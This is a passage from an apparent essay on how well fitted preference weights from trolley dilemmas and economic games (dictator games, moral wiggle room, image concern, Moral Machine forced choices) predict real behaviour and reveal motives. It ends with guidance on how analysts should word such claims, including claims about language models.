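| Imagined | 2.14 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Real | 1.35 | 0.7 to 2.7 |

Only the relationship with imagined choices was statistically significant, and Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for actual behaviour. Evans and Brandt (2019) replied that finding only one relationship significant doesn't show that the two differ. The log odds ratios are 0.76 and 0.30, each with a standard error of about 0.36. The difference of 0.46 has a standard error of 0.50, so it could easily be due to chance.

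In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), Bostyn and Roets accept that their study was too small to compare the two relationships. They maintain that it was large enough to detect a relationship with real choices, and put its chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.14 at 97%. That figure looks too high, because the standard error implied by their results gives a chance of only about 55%. The mouse experiment is therefore weak evidence that hypothetical answers fail to predict real choices.

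According to Bostyn and Roets, two other critics, Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene, argued that researchers use trolley problems to learn how changes to a dilemma alter people's judgments, not to rank people. In a separate commentary, Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defended hypothetical dilemmas as a way to study moral judgment. Few people ever face a trolley problem, but many judge others who face something similar. A weight fitted to someone's hypothetical answers could therefore describe her judgments of others well even if it predicts little about her own conduct.

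Later studies did find a relationship between hypothetical answers and real choices. Participants in the experiment with shocks to humans had answered hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier. According to the paper, those answers moderately predicted their real choices, but Bostyn calls the connection "very modest" in his own essay.

*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) found some connection between people's answers to hypothetical trolley problems and their choices about real money four to five years later. Dickinson recruited 301 people who had answered the hypothetical problems in an earlier study and gave them 15 new ones, in which the trolley would destroy other participants' $1 bonuses instead of killing people. The experimenter carried out some of the choices. People who had always minimised deaths in the earlier study were more likely to minimise lost bonuses (one-tailed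 p = 0.003). People who had failed to act when acting would have saved more lives were more likely to let extra bonuses be destroyed (p = 0.035). The evidence of a link was weaker for pulling the lever when this did no good (p = 0.072).

These results suggest that hypothetical answers tell us something about what a person will do. But the stakes in Dickinson's study were small, and more than four in five participants minimised the losses in every problem that had bonuses on both tracks. Many people who would sacrifice a stranger's dollar to reduce total losses would presumably not make the same choice if it meant the stranger's death.

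The type of real harm may matter too. Colman, Gold and Pulford point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had studied real versions before the mouse experiment. In one, participants' choices affected how many donated meals children would receive. Bostyn and Roets suggest that the results diverged partly because taking away a benefit differs from inflicting pain.

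### From the laboratory to everyday life

Dictator games use real money but are still an unusual situation. *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2019) compared participants' choices in several games with their behavior in the field and their own reports of past behavior. Choices in the games explained both poorly. The paper also includes a systematic review and meta-analysis of earlier studies.

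People may have a stable concern for others even if a weight fitted to a game only weakly predicts whether they help a stranger on one occasion, because helping also depends on their mood, their schedule and who is asking. Suppose underlying generosity in games and underlying generosity in daily life have a correlation of 0.5. If the game has a reliability of 0.6 and a single act of helping has a reliability of only 0.3, the observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.3) = 0.21. Recording many acts of helping would bring it closer to 0.5, but the correlation between the fitted weight and any single act would still be about 0.21.

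A weight fitted to a person's choices in one game may not predict their choices even in another game. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, measured two parameters of inequity aversion for each participant and tested whether these predicted the same person's choices in other games. The study used an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. They explain that most earlier tests had compared the distribution of choices across experiments with different participants. Inequity aversion predicted the behaviour of the whole group better than that of individuals.

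For example, suppose 40 of 100 participants dislike being ahead enough that the model predicts they will return cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose also that 40 of the 100 do return it, but that returning cooperation is unrelated to disliking being ahead.

| | Returns cooperation | Doesn't return it |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts cooperation | 16 | 24 |
| Model predicts no cooperation | 24 | 36 |

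The model predicts the group's rate of cooperation exactly but is right about only 52 of the 100 people. Predicting that nobody would cooperate would have been correct for 60 of them. A comparison between two different samples would show only that the rates match, so the model would look excellent.

Blanco and colleagues suggest that inequity aversion captures different motives in different games, and that these motives are weakly correlated within a person. Someone who rejects an unfair offer out of anger, for example, may not share money out of kindness. Some weights do carry over, though. The types that Bruhin and colleagues fitted to students' choices about dividing money predicted choices in trust games almost as well as a separate model for each student did. The problem also occurs in language models, whose test-based and game-based weights differ.

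### Giving that disappears when there is an excuse

A weight could predict an agent's behaviour in many settings without showing why the agent behaves that way. To study motives, experimenters change something that should matter only if people have a particular motive.

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked participants to choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. The equal split costs the participant $1 and gives the stranger $4 more, so an altruist would choose it if her weight is above 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20. In this version, 74% chose the equal split.

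In another version, participants still earned $6 from one option and $5 from the other, but they didn't know which option was better for the stranger. The stranger's payoffs of $1 and $5 were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case taking $6 would be best for both players. A participant could find out for free by clicking a button. Anyone with an altruism weight above 0.20 should click, because she might learn that she prefers the $5 option. With a weight of 0.35, looking is worth half of (0.35 × 4 − 0.65 × 1), or about 0.38 units of utility. But 44% of participants didn't look. When the payoffs were the same as in the original, only 38% chose the equal split.

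John List's *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007) tests a different change. In each pair of participants, both received $5 and one received another $5 that she could share. When the participants with the extra $5 could only give, 71% of them gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other person, 35% gave, and when they could take up to $5, 10% gave.

The utility functions described earlier can't explain this drop. They score each division of money by its payoffs, so someone who prefers giving $1 to giving nothing still prefers it when taking becomes possible. She also wouldn't prefer taking to giving, because her utility falls as the division moves away from her favourite. The share of givers should have stayed at 71%. A likely explanation is that giving nothing looks mean when it is the least generous option but decent when the participant could have taken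 money.

### Adding a term for image

Defenders of utility functions can reply that these experiments show only that the formula lacks a term, such as concern for one's image, and that researchers can add it without abandoning the approach.

Suppose a participant in the experiment by Dana and colleagues has an altruism weight of 0.15 and loses 0.5 units of utility if she knowingly takes $6 at the stranger's expense. The loss could come from seeming selfish to others or to herself. She avoids it if she takes the $6 without finding out how that affects the stranger.

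| Version | Option | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs known | Take $6, leaving the stranger $1 | 5.25 − 0.50 = 4.75 |
| Payoffs known | Split equally | 5.00 |
| Payoffs hidden | Take $6 without looking | 5.55 |
| Payoffs hidden | Look, then choose the better option | 5.43 |

She splits the money equally when she knows the payoffs, and chooses not to look when they are hidden. A researcher who had only seen her split the money would have inferred an altruism weight above 0.20. Adding an image term lets one utility function explain both choices, but it also means that the inferred weight partly measured something other than altruism.

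Adding terms also makes a model more flexible, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that a researcher who can choose any goal and any planner can explain any behaviour. An image term is informative only if it predicts new choices, such as the participant giving less when nobody can find out what she did. To estimate the term separately, the researcher has to vary how visible the choices are, just as estimating ρ requires varying the price of giving.

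The way researchers ask about moral choices can also change how much image matters. *Eliciting Moral Preferences* (Bénabou, Falk and colleagues, 2020) compares two common methods. In one, participants choose between doing the right thing and taking a specified amount of money. In the other, they make that choice for each amount on a list. In their model, concern for image makes people look more moral under both methods, but the single question exaggerates morality more when this concern is weak, and the list does when it is strong enough.

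The researchers tested this with nearly 700 participants, who chose between money for themselves and a €350 donation that would save one life on average. They varied the method and how visible the decision was, and found the predicted reversal. A comparison of two groups could therefore be wrong if it used a list for one group and a single question for the other, and the direction of the error would depend on how visible the choices were.

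The model also predicts that if people care enough about their image, some will refuse every amount on the list. Refusing them all makes a person's price look higher than refusing a single offer would, so someone concerned with image may make the same choices as a strict follower of duty. A rule weight at the limit the software allows might therefore reflect either an absolute principle or a desire to appear to have one.

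### Names that go beyond the choices

Researchers usually name a weight after the motive they think it represents. For example, they call a weight "utilitarian" if it favors sacrificing one person to save several. But utilitarianism also requires valuing everyone's welfare equally, including that of distant strangers, and sacrificial dilemmas don't test that.

*'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern for the greater good* (Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues, 2015) reported that people who were more willing to sacrifice someone did not show more impartial concern for others, and tended to score higher on measures of psychopathy and egoism. *Beyond sacrificial harm* (2018), by the same group, proposed measuring two tendencies separately: instrumental harm, the willingness to harm some people for a greater benefit, and impartial beneficence,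 concern for everyone's welfare regardless of who they are. In the general public, the two were only weakly related. People with more empathic concern tended to score higher on impartial beneficence but lower on instrumental harm.

A weight fitted to sacrificial dilemmas therefore can't replace an altruism weight. Dickinson's experiment avoids part of this confusion by including problems with one empty track, where a participant can save other people's bonuses without destroying anyone else's. In these problems, reluctance to sacrifice someone can't explain a failure to save the bonuses.

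In the mouse experiment, students with higher psychopathy scores were more favourable to sacrifice in the ten hypothetical dilemmas (a correlation of 0.24), but their scores didn't predict whether they pressed the real button. Bostyn and colleagues conclude that those who pressed it did so out of genuine concern for the greater good. Their data don't establish this, because empathic concern didn't predict the real choice either.

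Dickinson found that people who did well on a test of cognitive reflection (the tendency to check an intuitive answer before giving it) were less likely to count as utilitarian in hypothetical trolley problems, but more likely to when bonuses were at stake. This reversal would be hard to explain if "utilitarian" referred to the same trait in both cases.

The reasons participants gave in the experiment with human shocks show how a label can mislead. Some gave the expected reasons, such as reducing the number of people in pain or refusing to harm anyone. But one thought the pair would suffer less because "they have each other", while the third person was already unlucky to be sitting alone. A standard analysis would classify leaving the shock with the pair as following a duty not to harm, although this participant's reason was about how much people suffer. Another participant wanted fate to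 decide so as not to be responsible for choosing a victim. Stated reasons can be wrong too, but these show that one choice can have several plausible motives.

### Forced choices and equal treatment

The same question about what counts as a preference applies to the Moral Machine results. Bigman and Gray objected to forced choices and tested their objection by adding an option for the car to treat both groups equally. Most people chose that option over favouring someone by age, gender or social status.

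Awad and colleagues published a reply defending the value of forced choices. There is a good case for such choices if a car has to hit one group or the other, because "treat them equally" doesn't specify what the car should do. It could toss a coin, stay on course or hit the smaller group, and people who agree on equal treatment might disagree about which it requires. That answer may also appeal to people partly because it sounds fair, whereas a forced choice shows which group they favor when they have to decide.

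Both results can be correct. Suppose 80% of people want equal treatment, 19% want the car to favour the young and 1% want it to favour the old. If 70% of those who want equal treatment pick the young when forced to choose, the young will be spared in 56% + 19% = 75% of dilemmas, about the rate in the Moral Machine. The same answers could come from a population in which nobody wants equal treatment. The weight on youth would be the same in both populations and would predict forced choices equally well. But it would be wrong to conclude from the weight that most people in the first population want cars to favour the young, since only 19% do.

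The coin flips in the kidney experiments also suggest that a forced choice can reveal a preference that people would rather not act on. Such a preference is a poor basis for a rule, so someone designing a policy for cars or kidneys needs to ask both what people would choose if forced and whether they would want to act on that preference.

### What an analyst may write

The table gives examples of wording for different levels of evidence. The figures are invented.

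| Evidence | What the analyst may write |
|---|---|
| A model fitted to one set of choices | "Under this formula, an altruism weight of 0.35 best describes her 50 choices." |
| Held-out choices of the same kind, compared with a simple baseline | "The fitted model predicts 85% of her choices in further games of this kind, compared with 70% for a model of pure self-interest." |
| Hypothetical choices only | "She says that she would give up £15 to prevent the shocks." |
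| Forced choices only | "When they had to choose, respondents spared the young in 75% of dilemmas." |
| Matching averages in two settings | "The weights predict how often the group cooperates, but we have not tested whether they predict who does." |
| The same people's choices in two settings | "People with higher weights in the games also donated more (correlation 0.2)." |
| Experiments that vary information, options and visibility | "She gives about as much when she could avoid knowing the consequences, when she could take money and when nobody can see her choice. Concern for the other person explains this better than concern for her image does." |

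Only the last row supports a statement about motives, and only about the motives that the experiments could separate. A participant who passes all of these tests could still be following a private rule about giving. Testing for such a rule would require a further experiment, such as one that varies the chance that her choice takes effect.

Each statement about a language model should also give the version, prompt and settings. Saying that a model "cares about" something is harder to justify than saying it of a person, because the model's fitted weight can depend heavily on the persona in the prompt. An analyst can still write that the model, with a given prompt, chooses as if it put a weight of 0.35 on the other player's payoff.
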